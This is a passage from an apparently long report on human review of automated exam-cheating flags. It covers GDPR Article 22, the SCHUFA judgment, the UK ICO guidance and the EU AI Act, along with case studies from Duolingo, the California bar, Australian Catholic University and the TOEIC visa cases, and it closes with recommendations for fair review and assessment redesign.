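If the loose cut-off flags 1% of honest candidates and the reviewer upholds 29% of those flags, the institution wrongly finds 0.29% of honest candidates guilty, almost three times as many as with the strict automatic cut-off. It also catches about 19 more cheats, roughly one for each additional honest candidate it finds guilty. To find as few honest candidates guilty as the strict cut-off does, the reviewer would have to uphold no more than 10% of wrong flags. Duolingo's proctors upheld 29% of the flags they reviewed, and those flags were probably easier to reject than real mistakes.

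The strict cut-off with review has the lowest cost of the four, but the calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally good at both cut-offs. Honest candidates who score above the strict cut-off look more like cheats than those just above the loose one, so the reviewer may uphold more than 29% of the flags against them. Even if the reviewer upheld every flag, there would be no more false findings than the ten that the automatic procedure produces.

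## When the law treats a decision as automated

A reviewer who upholds most wrong flags gives candidates little more protection than the software alone, but the institution can still say that a person decided. That claim has limits under data protection law in the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom (UK), which gives candidates additional rights if no person took a real part in a decision with serious consequences for them. An institution whose staff only sign off flags may therefore have duties to candidates that it doesn't realise it has. These laws also cover American testing organisations that offer their tests to people in the EU or the UK.

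### Solely automated decisions with significant effects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

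Article 22 does not apply when a person decides with the help of software. The rest of the GDPR still does, including the duties to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. The difficulty is telling whether a person made the decision or merely approved the software's output. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

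In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber had made automated decisions when it removed drivers it accused of fraud from its app. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's signals, but the court was not persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, and it treated the removals as automated decisions. An exam flag that a proctor confirms without looking further is a close parallel.

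The effect on the candidate must also be serious enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, gives the refusal of a licence as an example of a legal effect. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also lists education, employment and reputation among the interests to consider, with the award of grades as one example. A finding of misconduct can harm all three. Cancelling a licensing exam result without accusing the candidate of misconduct would probably qualify too, since the candidate cannot practise without the result. A compulsory workshop that leaves no record might not be serious enough.

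A flag that a reviewer clears within the normal waiting time probably has no significant effect, but an automatic hold on a result can have one. The ICO gives the similar example of software freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud. If Marta's result is held past her university's deadline, the hold may be a significant decision even if a careful reviewer later clears her. The same hold only inconveniences a candidate with no deadline. The ICO advises organisations that cannot reliably tell such people apart to apply the safeguards to everyone.

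### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a company can be making a decision even if it only supplies scores.

After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

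The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

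The CJEU judges worried that people would lose protection if the score were treated as a preparatory step and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Both companies could then have avoided Article 22. The court also described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

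### What this could mean for a proctoring company

Suppose a proctoring company scores exam sessions for a university and flags 258 of them, and the university cancels the results in 250 of those cases (97%). The score evaluates candidates' behaviour, which fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, and no person takes part in calculating it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score would itself be an automated decision, even if the contract called it "only a flag".

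This is an inference, because no court or data protection authority appears to have applied the judgment to exam proctoring. One reason for caution is that SCHUFA decided for itself how and why to process people's data, which made it a "controller" under the GDPR, whereas a proctoring company often acts on a university's instructions. The university would then be responsible for the score as well as the cancellation, and could not simply refer a student to the company for an explanation. A testing organisation that runs its own software is in the same position.

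The other reason is that a high rate of upheld flags can simply mean the flags are accurate. If 97% of them are right, a perfect reviewer who studies every recording also upholds 97%. That reviewer cancels results because of what the recording shows, whereas the bank in the SCHUFA case refused loans because of the score. A court would therefore need to know what the reviewer does when the other evidence does not support a flag, and a high rate alone should be enough to make a regulator ask.

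If the score is an automated decision, one of the three exceptions must apply. Consent is doubtful, since a student who has to sit an exam can hardly refuse. A private testing company has a better chance with the contract exception, but it would have to show that deciding without a person is necessary, which is hard if its competitors use proctors.

### Rulings on exam proctoring

Courts and regulators have mostly dealt with whether a university may record students at all. In 2020 student councils at the University of Amsterdam asked the Amsterdam District Court to stop the university from using the proctoring program Proctorio during the pandemic. The court refused, accepting that the university could process the data as part of its public task of holding exams, and an appeal court upheld the result in 2021. The case is useful to a university that needs a legal basis for remote proctoring,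 but it offers little guidance on reviewers who approve flags without checking them.

Italy's data protection authority reached a very different result in September 2021, when it fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000. Bocconi had used software from Respondus that recorded students and marked unusual behaviour for a teacher to check. The authority found that the university had no valid basis for processing the students' biometric data, because they could not consent freely, and had told them too little. The authority did not list Article 22 among the provisions Bocconi had breached.

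Portugal's authority came closer to the question in the same year, in a decision on another university's use of proctoring software. Teachers made the final decision, but the authority was concerned that, without guidance on how to interpret the scores, they would tend to confirm whatever the system indicated. It described this tendency, known as automation bias, as a legal problem two years before SCHUFA.

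### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would restate Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A recital in a working text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, explains that an automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

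A testing company would then no longer lose the contract exception merely because proctors were available. Candidates would keep the right to human intervention, but they might have to ask for it, and might get it only after the company had cancelled their result.

The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March it welcomed a draft compromise in the Council of the EU, which appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A later Council draft, dated 21 May, does amend the article but seems to restore the wording that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions.

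The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook*. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, does not mention Article 22. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply until the negotiations finish.

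### The British rules

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

The new rules allow most automated decisions if the organisation has a lawful basis and provides safeguards. It must tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These articles would therefore allow a British university to let software find a student guilty if it offered all four safeguards. A university in the EU would also need one of the three exceptions to apply.

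Stricter rules apply to sensitive categories of data, which include biometric data used to identify someone. An organisation may use such data to make a significant automated decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires or permits the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Face recognition and the behavioural fingerprints that Niu and colleagues built from typing are meant to identify a person, so the stricter rules would apply to an automated verdict that someone else sat Marta's test. They probably don't apply to an equally serious accusation of copying if the model uses her typing rhythm only to detect copying.

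In its draft guidance the ICO explains what it expects of a person who is meaningfully involved. They should:

- review the decision at a point when this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

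A person has to review every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not sufficient, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Human involvement in designing the system does not count either, so an exam board cannot rely on the committee that chose its cut-off. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

One example in the ICO's guidance is close to an exam flag. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. But the manager can easily verify lateness, while a proctor reviewing a high copying score has no comparable fact to look up. The guidance would be more useful to examining bodies if it included an example in which the system's output is an inference.

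The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026 and had apparently not published a final version by October, so the criteria may change. The government can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether particular kinds of review count as meaningful. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

### Four procedures tested

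A reviewer who has full authority to reject a flag but sees only the score would fail the ICO's draft test, because they cannot consider the data behind the decision. Showing them the recording would help if they had time to watch it.

A reviewer who has the recording, the training and the authority, and still upholds 99% of flags, is harder to judge. In the invented cohort, where 98 of 258 flags are wrong, this reviewer rejects about three flags and so upholds at least 95 wrong ones. Their review has almost no effect on the outcome. If 99% of the flags had been right, the same uphold rate could reflect excellent work. An institution that wants to defend the rate needs an estimate of how many of its flags are correct, and the reviewer's notes on individual cases.

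A system that records guilt unless the student objects would be automated under both sets of rules. Nobody considers the case before the decision takes effect, and a student who misses the email never has a reviewer. In a matching example from the ICO, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. Such a system must give people the right to object in Britain, but that safeguard does not make the original decision a human one. Adelphi's professor thought his university's system worked roughly like this, though the court annulled the university's finding against Orion Newby on grounds of fairness, not data protection.

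In Britain, the TOEFL software that ends a session when it detects a screen-sharing tool may not be making an automated decision in the legal sense, though it seems the clearest example of the four. The ICO distinguishes between a system that evaluates someone and one that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. "No screen-sharing programs" looks like such a rule. Software that ends a session because a candidate's face no longer seems to match their photograph has evaluated the candidate, so it would not be excluded on this ground. The effect on the candidate also matters, since losing a session may not be significant if they can have a free retest the next day.

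The distinction between rules and evaluations could be abused. "Cancel every session with a score above 0.9" is a rule set by a person, but the score is an evaluation, so by its own reasoning the ICO should treat the cancellation as a decision.

### Exam monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves, including those that only assist a person. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests in educational and vocational institutions. That plainly covers a university's proctoring software. It is less clear whether it covers software that monitors a language test that a private company sells to the public, or a detector that checks coursework written over several weeks.

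Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An institution that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

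The Act exempts systems from these duties if they perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated analysis of a person's behaviour, so software that analyses a candidate's gaze or typing for signs of cheating is not exempt. Its vendor cannot avoid the duties by arguing that a flag only prepares for a human assessment. In SCHUFA, the judges likewise refused to let a company avoid the rules by calling its score preparatory. A program that only sorts recordings by exam date could qualify for the exemption.

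If an institution bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects a candidate, the Act lets the candidate ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike the protection in Article 22, this right applies even when a person made the decision. A student whom a panel found guilty of misconduct after a flag could therefore ask how much the flag influenced the decision.

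These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. In May, Parliament and the Council agreed a new timetable for high-risk areas, including education (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties for systems in these areas now start on 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Candidates in the EU will have to rely mainly on the GDPR for at least three more exam seasons.

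### Whether the rules legitimise weak review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy researcher Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people usually cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors from those who chose it to the employee who signed the decision.

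Exam review partly supports this criticism. Duolingo's proctors had the recordings, written instructions and the power to reject a flag, so they could plausibly have met the ICO's criteria. They still upheld half of the planted flags in the first study. The criteria mostly concern the conditions in which a reviewer works and don't test how often the reviewer catches a mistake.

The rules may even reward a weak review, because an institution can reduce its legal duties by adding a person who changes very little. A British student found guilty in a decision made by software alone has a legal right to the four safeguards. If a hurried proctor confirms the same flag and a regulator accepts the review as meaningful, the student loses that right and has to rely on the university's own procedure.

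Defenders can answer that token review does not satisfy the rules, as the Uber case showed. The draft guidance asks for review to have an "actual impact on the outcome", which would allow the ICO to demand figures on how often reviewers reject flags. The institution must also still process data fairly and accurately after a person joins the process. And if the law required no human involvement, nobody would be in a position to stop a bad system, as happened in Michigan.

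This reply is convincing about the law as written but less so about how organisations apply it. In a draft impact assessment of its guidance, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It also found that many employers who automate hiring probably rely on solely automated decisions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. Rejected job applicants seldom learn how the decision was made, and accused students may not know how long the reviewer spent on their file.

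Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that its form of oversight works, and to let the public examine the evidence. He does not propose removing people from these decisions. His approach suits exams unusually well because a testing organisation can measure its reviewers with planted flags, while a welfare office would find it hard to test its staff with fictional claimants. A regulator could ask for such a test before accepting that a review is meaningful. Institutions could also remove the incentive for weak review themselves by giving the four British safeguards to every candidate who faces a penalty after a flag, whether a person or software made the decision.

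## How examining bodies and universities carry out review

An institution can promise careful human review in writing even if its staff lack the time or evidence to provide it. The gap between rules and practice was fairly small at Duolingo and much larger at the California bar, at an Australian university and in a British visa scandal.

### Duolingo's proctors

At least two proctors independently review each session of Duolingo's English test, according to the test's technical manual (Duolingo, 2025). A senior proctor or operations manager does a third review when a case needs one. Software assists the proctors throughout, but they decide whether to certify the result.

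On its blog, Duolingo describes three tiers of proctors. The first tier checks identity documents and looks for suspicious behaviour. The second consists of specialists in teaching English, who spend most of their time on the recorded interview. Senior staff in the third tier take the most complex cases. The proctors are anonymous to test takers and to one another, which makes bribery and pressure difficult.

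Other accounts suggest that fewer people check each flag. TOEFL Resources, a blog about English tests, reports that Duolingo said in a question-and-answer session that one proctor reviews about 90% of tests and two review about 10%. Belzak and colleagues state that only one proctor reviewed each genuine copying flag in their data. The procedure may have changed between these accounts, or the second proctor may focus on the interview and leave the copying flag to the first. In the second case, a candidate with a typing flag would still depend on one person's judgement.

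Whether a candidate can appeal depends on the outcome, as Duolingo's *What are the consequences for violating the rules* explains:

| Outcome | Duolingo's conclusion | Consequence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | The test environment may not have been secure | No certified result; a retake if the candidate has attempts left | No |
| Possible misconduct | Strong evidence of outside help | The candidate loses the test credit | Yes |
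| Evident misconduct | The candidate had outside help | Permanent ban | Yes |

Appeals are free, and candidates have 72 hours to file one and receive an answer within four business days. The quick answer helps anyone with a deadline, but 72 hours is very little time to get a doctor's letter. The manual does not mention giving candidates the recording. According to Arno's *What To Do If Your Duolingo English Test Was Not Certified*, a test-preparation guide, a candidate can appeal only once and the appeals specialist's decision is final.

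Offering a retake instead of an appeal is reasonable for the mildest outcome. But Duolingo may also suspend a candidate for a year over a pattern of rule violations, and someone who habitually looks away while thinking could collect several violations without being able to contest any of them. Duolingo could address this by having a new reviewer check the earlier violations before it suspends anyone.

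Duolingo also monitors its proctors. Monthly reports identify those whose decisions are unusual, and a training tool shows proctors how the majority judged a practice session. Managers track how long reviews take and how often experienced proctors overturn less experienced colleagues' decisions. These checks mostly measure consistency. Because the training tool teaches the majority's answer, it would spread any mistake that most proctors make, such as upholding the planted flags against Chinese test takers.

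### The California bar exam of October 2020

Nearly 9,000 people took California's bar exam online in October 2020, using proctoring software from ExamSoft. The software flagged 3,190 of them, more than a third, according to EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against such software. A later EFF article reported that the State Bar cleared 98% of the flagged candidates after further review and implicated 47.

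If those 47 cheated and everyone else was honest, fewer than 2% of the flags were correct and about 35% of honest candidates were flagged. Some of the 47 may have been innocent, and some cleared candidates may have cheated without leaving evidence. But about 1,550 of the cleared candidates would have to have cheated for even half of the flags to be correct.

Many flags recorded real events that had little to do with cheating. The software apparently could not use the built-in microphone on many Lenovo laptops, so it flagged their users for silence. It flagged other candidates because their eyes were out of view, and some were reportedly flagged for phone use after calling technical support. A silent recording leaves a gap in supervision, but it is not evidence that the candidate did anything wrong.

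ExamSoft told US senators that trained people review the recordings and that a second person examines any discrepancies. If that happened in California, human reviewers had already seen these flags and sent the State Bar thousands that it then rejected. The reviewers may have checked only whether the flagged event occurred, leaving the Bar to decide whether it broke a rule. Both checks can be called human review, but only deciding whether a rule was broken protects a candidate.

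Many candidates learned they had been flagged from a formal notice with a one-line summary, such as that their eyes had been out of view for a long time. They had ten days to reply and could not see the video first, although the Bar's own guidelines required it to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. Law school deans asked the Bar to show candidates the recordings. They also pointed out that candidates who contested a flag had their results withheld and could not apply for another exam while they waited.

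The Bar's final decisions seem to have protected nearly everyone, but its procedure first put honest people through weeks of uncertainty. It could have avoided much of this by setting aside the microphone faults and watching the remaining recordings before writing to anyone.

### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) adopted a sound rule on detectors soon after Turnitin added AI detection to its software. In May 2023, ACU told staff in *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* not to refer a case on the detector's result alone. In August 2024, it added that its academic integrity team would dismiss any referral that contained no other indication of AI use.

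Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports students' accounts to the Australian broadcaster ABC. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that ACU regularly relied on the AI detector's report alone. The detector attributed 84% of one paramedic student's essay to AI. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him his essay again without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which ACU says it no longer does.

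According to internal documents, ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any where the detector was the only evidence.

The ABC's 90% figure is the share of referrals that concerned AI, but some later accounts misreport it. The Daily Perspective's *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026) claims that 90% of cases were overturned or unsubstantiated and that ACU wrongly accused all 6,000 students. The ABC's reporting supports neither claim, and the only published figure for dismissals comes from the university itself.

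The dismissal figure is not an error rate either, and it is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Broadley said that AI was involved in about half of confirmed breaches. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI, only ten concerned anything else, so at most about 20 could have been confirmed as breaches. With 25 dismissed, at least 55 would have been neither confirmed nor dismissed. Either far fewer than 90% of referrals concerned AI, or ACU settled many of them without confirming a breach, or it confirmed some AI referrals as breaches of another kind. Only figures broken down by case type and outcome could resolve this.

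Even if ACU applied its rule to every case, the rule came too late to protect students. Dismissing a weak referral does not undo the harm if the student has already been accused and lost access to a result. The nursing student mentioned earlier, who blamed a withheld result for the loss of a job, waited six months before ACU cleared her. Someone has to check a referral for corroboration before the university contacts the student.

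Corroborating evidence also has to help distinguish misconduct from honest work. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* suggests looking for invented references and very short editing times, which are useful signs, but also for slightly off-topic material and an absence of typing errors. Many honest essays share those last two features, especially now that spelling checkers are standard.

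ACU (2025) announced on 12 March that it would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March. Bergin reports that the university had known of problems for more than a year. ACU had listed the detector's report among the supporting evidence that lecturers could attach to a referral, but later removed it from the list. Accusations continued without the detector. In September 2025, a student posted that staff suspected AI had produced a heart rate in an assignment, and the student asked how else anyone could write one.

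### TOEIC and the British visa cases

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed stand-ins taking ETS's TOEIC English test for people who needed British visas. ETS then searched its recordings of the speaking test for voices that appeared under several candidates' names. Software flagged possible matches and two trained listeners checked them. ETS classed a result as invalid if the listeners confirmed the match. It classed other results as questionable, often because the candidate had used a test centre with many invalid results.

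The National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending, examined the government's response in *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). ETS had classed 58% of about 58,000 British tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. The Home Office cancelled or refused visas because of invalid results, but generally let people with questionable results take another test. The Home Office could not check ETS's method itself and did not ask an outside expert to check it before acting. By March 2019, about 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, some for other reasons.

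Expert evidence later suggested that the voice matching was fairly accurate. Peter French, a forensic speech scientist commissioned by the Home Office, estimated in 2016 that well under 1% of honest candidates would be wrongly matched after the listeners' checks, provided the software worked as well as it had in a pilot. Even a 1% rate would have produced at most about 580 wrong matches among some 34,000 invalid results. On that estimate, most of the accused had used a stand-in, but several hundred people could still have wrongly lost their right to stay in Britain.

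French's estimate covered only errors in comparing voices. If a test centre had stored a recording under the wrong name, the listeners could match the voice correctly and ETS would still accuse the wrong person. A second listener would not catch this error, because both hear the same file. The candidate also could not clear herself by pointing out that the voice was not hers, because someone who had hired a stand-in could truthfully say the same.

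Tribunals spent years assessing evidence that the Home Office had acted on within months. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal found many weaknesses in the Home Office's general evidence about the method. It held that this evidence was only just strong enough to require an answer from the two men in the case, and it accepted their answers. In *DK and RK* (2022), the tribunal examined the same kind of evidence more fully and considered it much stronger.

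Many of the accused could appeal only after leaving Britain. In *Ahsan* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that this was not an adequate remedy for people who needed to give evidence in person. The NAO reported about 12,500 appeals, of which about 3,600 had succeeded. Those figures do not show how many people were innocent, because an appeal could also succeed on other grounds, such as family life.

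The Home Office could have offered everyone a supervised retest before cancelling their visa. The retest would have shown whether they met the language requirement, without sending anyone abroad on the basis of a voice match. Passing would not have proved innocence, because a fluent speaker might still have used a stand-in in 2012.

### What sound review consists of

Things went wrong at different points in these cases, so no single safeguard would have prevented all the harm. Duolingo has tested planted flags and a stronger corroboration rule on working exam reviewers. The argument for most of the other measures rests on calculation, research in other fields or principle.

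| Measure | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for flagging and deciding | Staff treat a flag as proof | Calculation from error rates and costs |
| Evidence before the score | The score anchors the reviewer | Experiments in other fields |
| Required corroboration | The reviewer only repeats the software's judgement | Tested at Duolingo, without random assignment |
| A second reader | One person's mistake decides the case | Mixed results in other fields |
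| Early notice and full evidence | Innocent explanations come too late | Recommended |
| No penalty while a case is open | The delay punishes honest people | Recommended |
| An independent appeal | People defend their own decisions | Recommended |
| Planted flags | Nobody knows how often reviewers uphold wrong flags | Tested at Duolingo |
| Published rates by group | Errors fall on one group unnoticed | Recommended |
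| A sample of unflagged cases | Nobody knows how much cheating the system misses | Recommended |

Duolingo describes proctors using the software's flags while they review a session, although it would take little effort to have them look at the evidence before seeing the flags. A testing organisation could show the proctor three short passages from a recording, only one of which the software had flagged, and ask which looked suspicious. A proctor who was guessing would pick the flagged passage a third of the time. If proctors picked it much more often, that would mean the recording contained something a person could see without the software's prompting.

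A second reader helps most if they do not know what the first decided and can look at different material. In the TOEIC cases, a second reader could have checked how the test centre had labelled its recordings. For an essay, one reader might examine the document's history while another questions the student.

Notice can also come too early or too late. California wrote to candidates before it had sorted out the microphone faults, while ACU students said they heard only at the end of the semester. A good time to give notice is after a reviewer has found something that needs an explanation and before anyone has decided what it means.

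A university can easily follow a ban on penalties during an investigation. It can let the student enrol, graduate provisionally and apply for jobs with a transcript that does not mention the case. A licensing body cannot issue a licence it may have to withdraw, so it has to rely on fast decisions and early retests. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, published in The Conversation, recommends short investigations and access to counsellors, and notes that international students are less likely to seek psychological support.

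A university would not need many planted flags. If reviewers upheld 29 out of 100, the true rate would probably lie between 21% and 39%, precise enough to show that a policy of reviewing every flag needs attention. The university could plant the flags on essays that students had written under supervision, but it would have to keep those essays out of the real disciplinary process.

EFF has asked proctoring companies to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage. Such figures should come with the totals they are drawn from. If a university makes 100 findings, ten students appeal and five win, it has reversed half of the appealed findings but only 5% of all findings. The 90 students who did not appeal may have been guilty or too exhausted to continue.

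### Hours and backlogs

At 20 minutes each, the 258 flags in the invented cohort take 86 hours to review, or a little over two weeks of full-time work for one person. Some of the safeguards need considerably more:

| Task | Cases | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| First review of every flag | 258 | 86 |
| Second review of flags the first reader upholds | 168 | 56 |
| Planted flags | 100 | 33 |
| Sample of unflagged sessions | 300 | 100 |
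| Total | 826 | 275 |

The number of second reviews is based on the first-reader error rates used earlier. The whole team needs the planted flags only once or twice a year. The unflagged sample is the worst value for money, because on average it would contain about one of the 40 cheats the system missed, and there is a 29% chance it would contain none. An institution with little money could sample more heavily from sessions just below the cut-off, where missed cheats are probably more common, as long as it does not apply the result to all unflagged sessions.

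Reviewing California's 3,190 flags at 20 minutes each would have taken 1,063 hours, or more than six months of one person's work. Essays can take longer to review than recordings. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, a report in the student magazine *Farrago*, an anonymous tutor at the University of Melbourne said the university paid for 30 minutes per essay, but a real check for AI use took about two hours. At that rate, checking 258 essays would take 516 hours.

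Backlogs grow quickly once flags exceed review capacity. Suppose a team can review 120 cases a week and receives 180. After a 12-week semester, 720 cases are waiting, and a newly flagged student will wait six weeks before anyone opens the file. The team could keep up by spending 13 minutes on each case instead of 20, but reviewers would have less time to look for evidence that contradicts the flag.

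Long waits also weaken the evidence. One Melbourne student told Farrago that the university accused them in March over an essay they had submitted four months earlier. By then a student may have deleted drafts and forgotten why they chose a phrase. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the only question was whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. To answer that, an honest student would have to explain how a detector works. The university dropped the allegation a week after the hearing.

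Overloaded staff may also start to discourage referrals. The Melbourne tutor described backlogs of months and pressure not to send so many cases. Such pressure can change who is investigated without anyone deciding on a new cut-off, because lecturers will respond to it differently. This is one person's account, and the student union's advocacy service told Farrago that training and policy reforms in 2025 had improved matters. ACU's complaints team similarly cited high volumes and too few staff to one student, and called ten weeks "well within the timeframe allowed".

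Some institutions have responded by not reviewing flags at all. An audit at the University of Iowa, cited by EFF, found that only 14% of teaching staff analysed their results from the proctoring program Proctorio. An institution that cannot review all its flags should openly raise the cut-off and discard the flags below it. In the invented cohort, reviewing only the 130 very high scores takes 43 hours. With a fallible reviewer, this also does less harm than reviewing everything, as the earlier calculation showed.

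### What sector bodies advise

Guidance for the testing industry supports several of these measures. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, says that when an organisation cancels or withholds results over suspected irregularities, test takers should receive an explanation of the type of evidence and the procedure, a timely opportunity to respond and, on request, the evidence itself. California's 2020 notices fell well short of this standard.

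The Association of Test Publishers, the industry's trade body, issued guidance on AI in 2024. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) cites it among policies that treat human oversight as crucial at critical decision points. Most of the researchers work for Duolingo, and the paper uses the company's proctors as one of its examples.

In Britain, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the main exam boards for school qualifications. Its *AI Use in Assessments* allows teachers to use detectors, but only as part of a wider check on whether the work is the student's own, which includes comparing it with their earlier work. Its malpractice rules entitle an accused candidate to know the allegation and the evidence, to respond, and to be told how to appeal.

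The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) places the burden of proof on the university. Under its good practice framework, the people who decide a case or an appeal should have had no earlier involvement in it. A student can usually go to the OIA only after completing the university's own procedure, so this independent check is rarely quick. The OIA does not overrule academic judgement, which limits what it can do about a marker's opinion that an essay reads as if AI wrote it.

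Australia's university regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), puts more weight on prevention. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), it warns that universities are unlikely to detect AI use in unsupervised work with certainty, and sets out ways to redesign assessment instead.

Universities have split over AI detectors. The University of Cape Town announced that it would stop using Turnitin's AI score from October 2025 (Cape Times, 2025). The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives unreliability and bias against non-native speakers as reasons for doing the same in September 2025. Curtin University (2025) announced that it would disable the feature for 2026. But *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI* (Bergin, 2025) reports that at least a dozen Australian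 universities were still using AI detection in October 2025. The University of Melbourne kept Turnitin's detector with restrictions, and its *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* suggests that staff use it only on texts of more than 300 words, concentrate on scores of at least 20%, and consider whether the subject or the student's style is formulaic.

Switching off the detector removes one source of false accusations, but not suspicion. If a university still sets unsupervised essays and bans AI, its lecturers have to rely on their own impressions, and many people recognise AI-written prose little better than chance. A university that gives up detection therefore also needs to change what it assesses.

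### Redesigning assessment

The University of Sydney divides its assessments into two lanes, secure and open. Supervised assessments in the secure lane establish what a student can do. Students may use AI in the open lane, so lecturers have no reason to investigate whether they used it. Danny Liu, who helped develop the system, told Bergin that the university wants to verify whether students are learning, not whether they are cheating.

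TEQSA describes three routes to similar results. A university can place secure assessments at selected points across a degree, include at least one in every unit, or combine the two. The first route needs fewer supervised assessments, but departments have to agree on who will test which skills. The second is easier to organise because each lecturer can act alone, although a student taking four units in a semester faces at least four secure assessments.

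Oral examinations are one secure format. For a course of 300 students, 15-minute orals take 75 hours of staff time with one examiner and 150 with two. Marking 300 essays at the 30 minutes each that Melbourne's tutor described also takes 150 hours, so replacing the essays with two-examiner orals would take about the same staff time. If the university keeps the essays too, the orals add another 150 hours.

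Questioning a random selection of students takes less time. In the earlier example of deterrence, a one-in-five chance of detection was enough. Sixty orals, or 15 hours of one examiner's time, would reach that chance if an oral exposed every cheat. But some cheats study the essay they submitted, so the university would have to question more students. It would also have to treat a poor performance as a reason to look further rather than as a finding, because some honest students freeze.

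Supervised assessment also has drawbacks for students. A timed exam favours people who think quickly and write well under pressure, and some candidates who were spared travel by home exams must again go to an exam hall. Timed exams also cannot test some of the skills an essay tests, such as finding sources over several weeks and revising an argument. The Melbourne tutor objected to the move to supervised assessment for this reason, insisting on "the absolute centrality of the essay" because writing essays teaches students to structure an argument and think independently.

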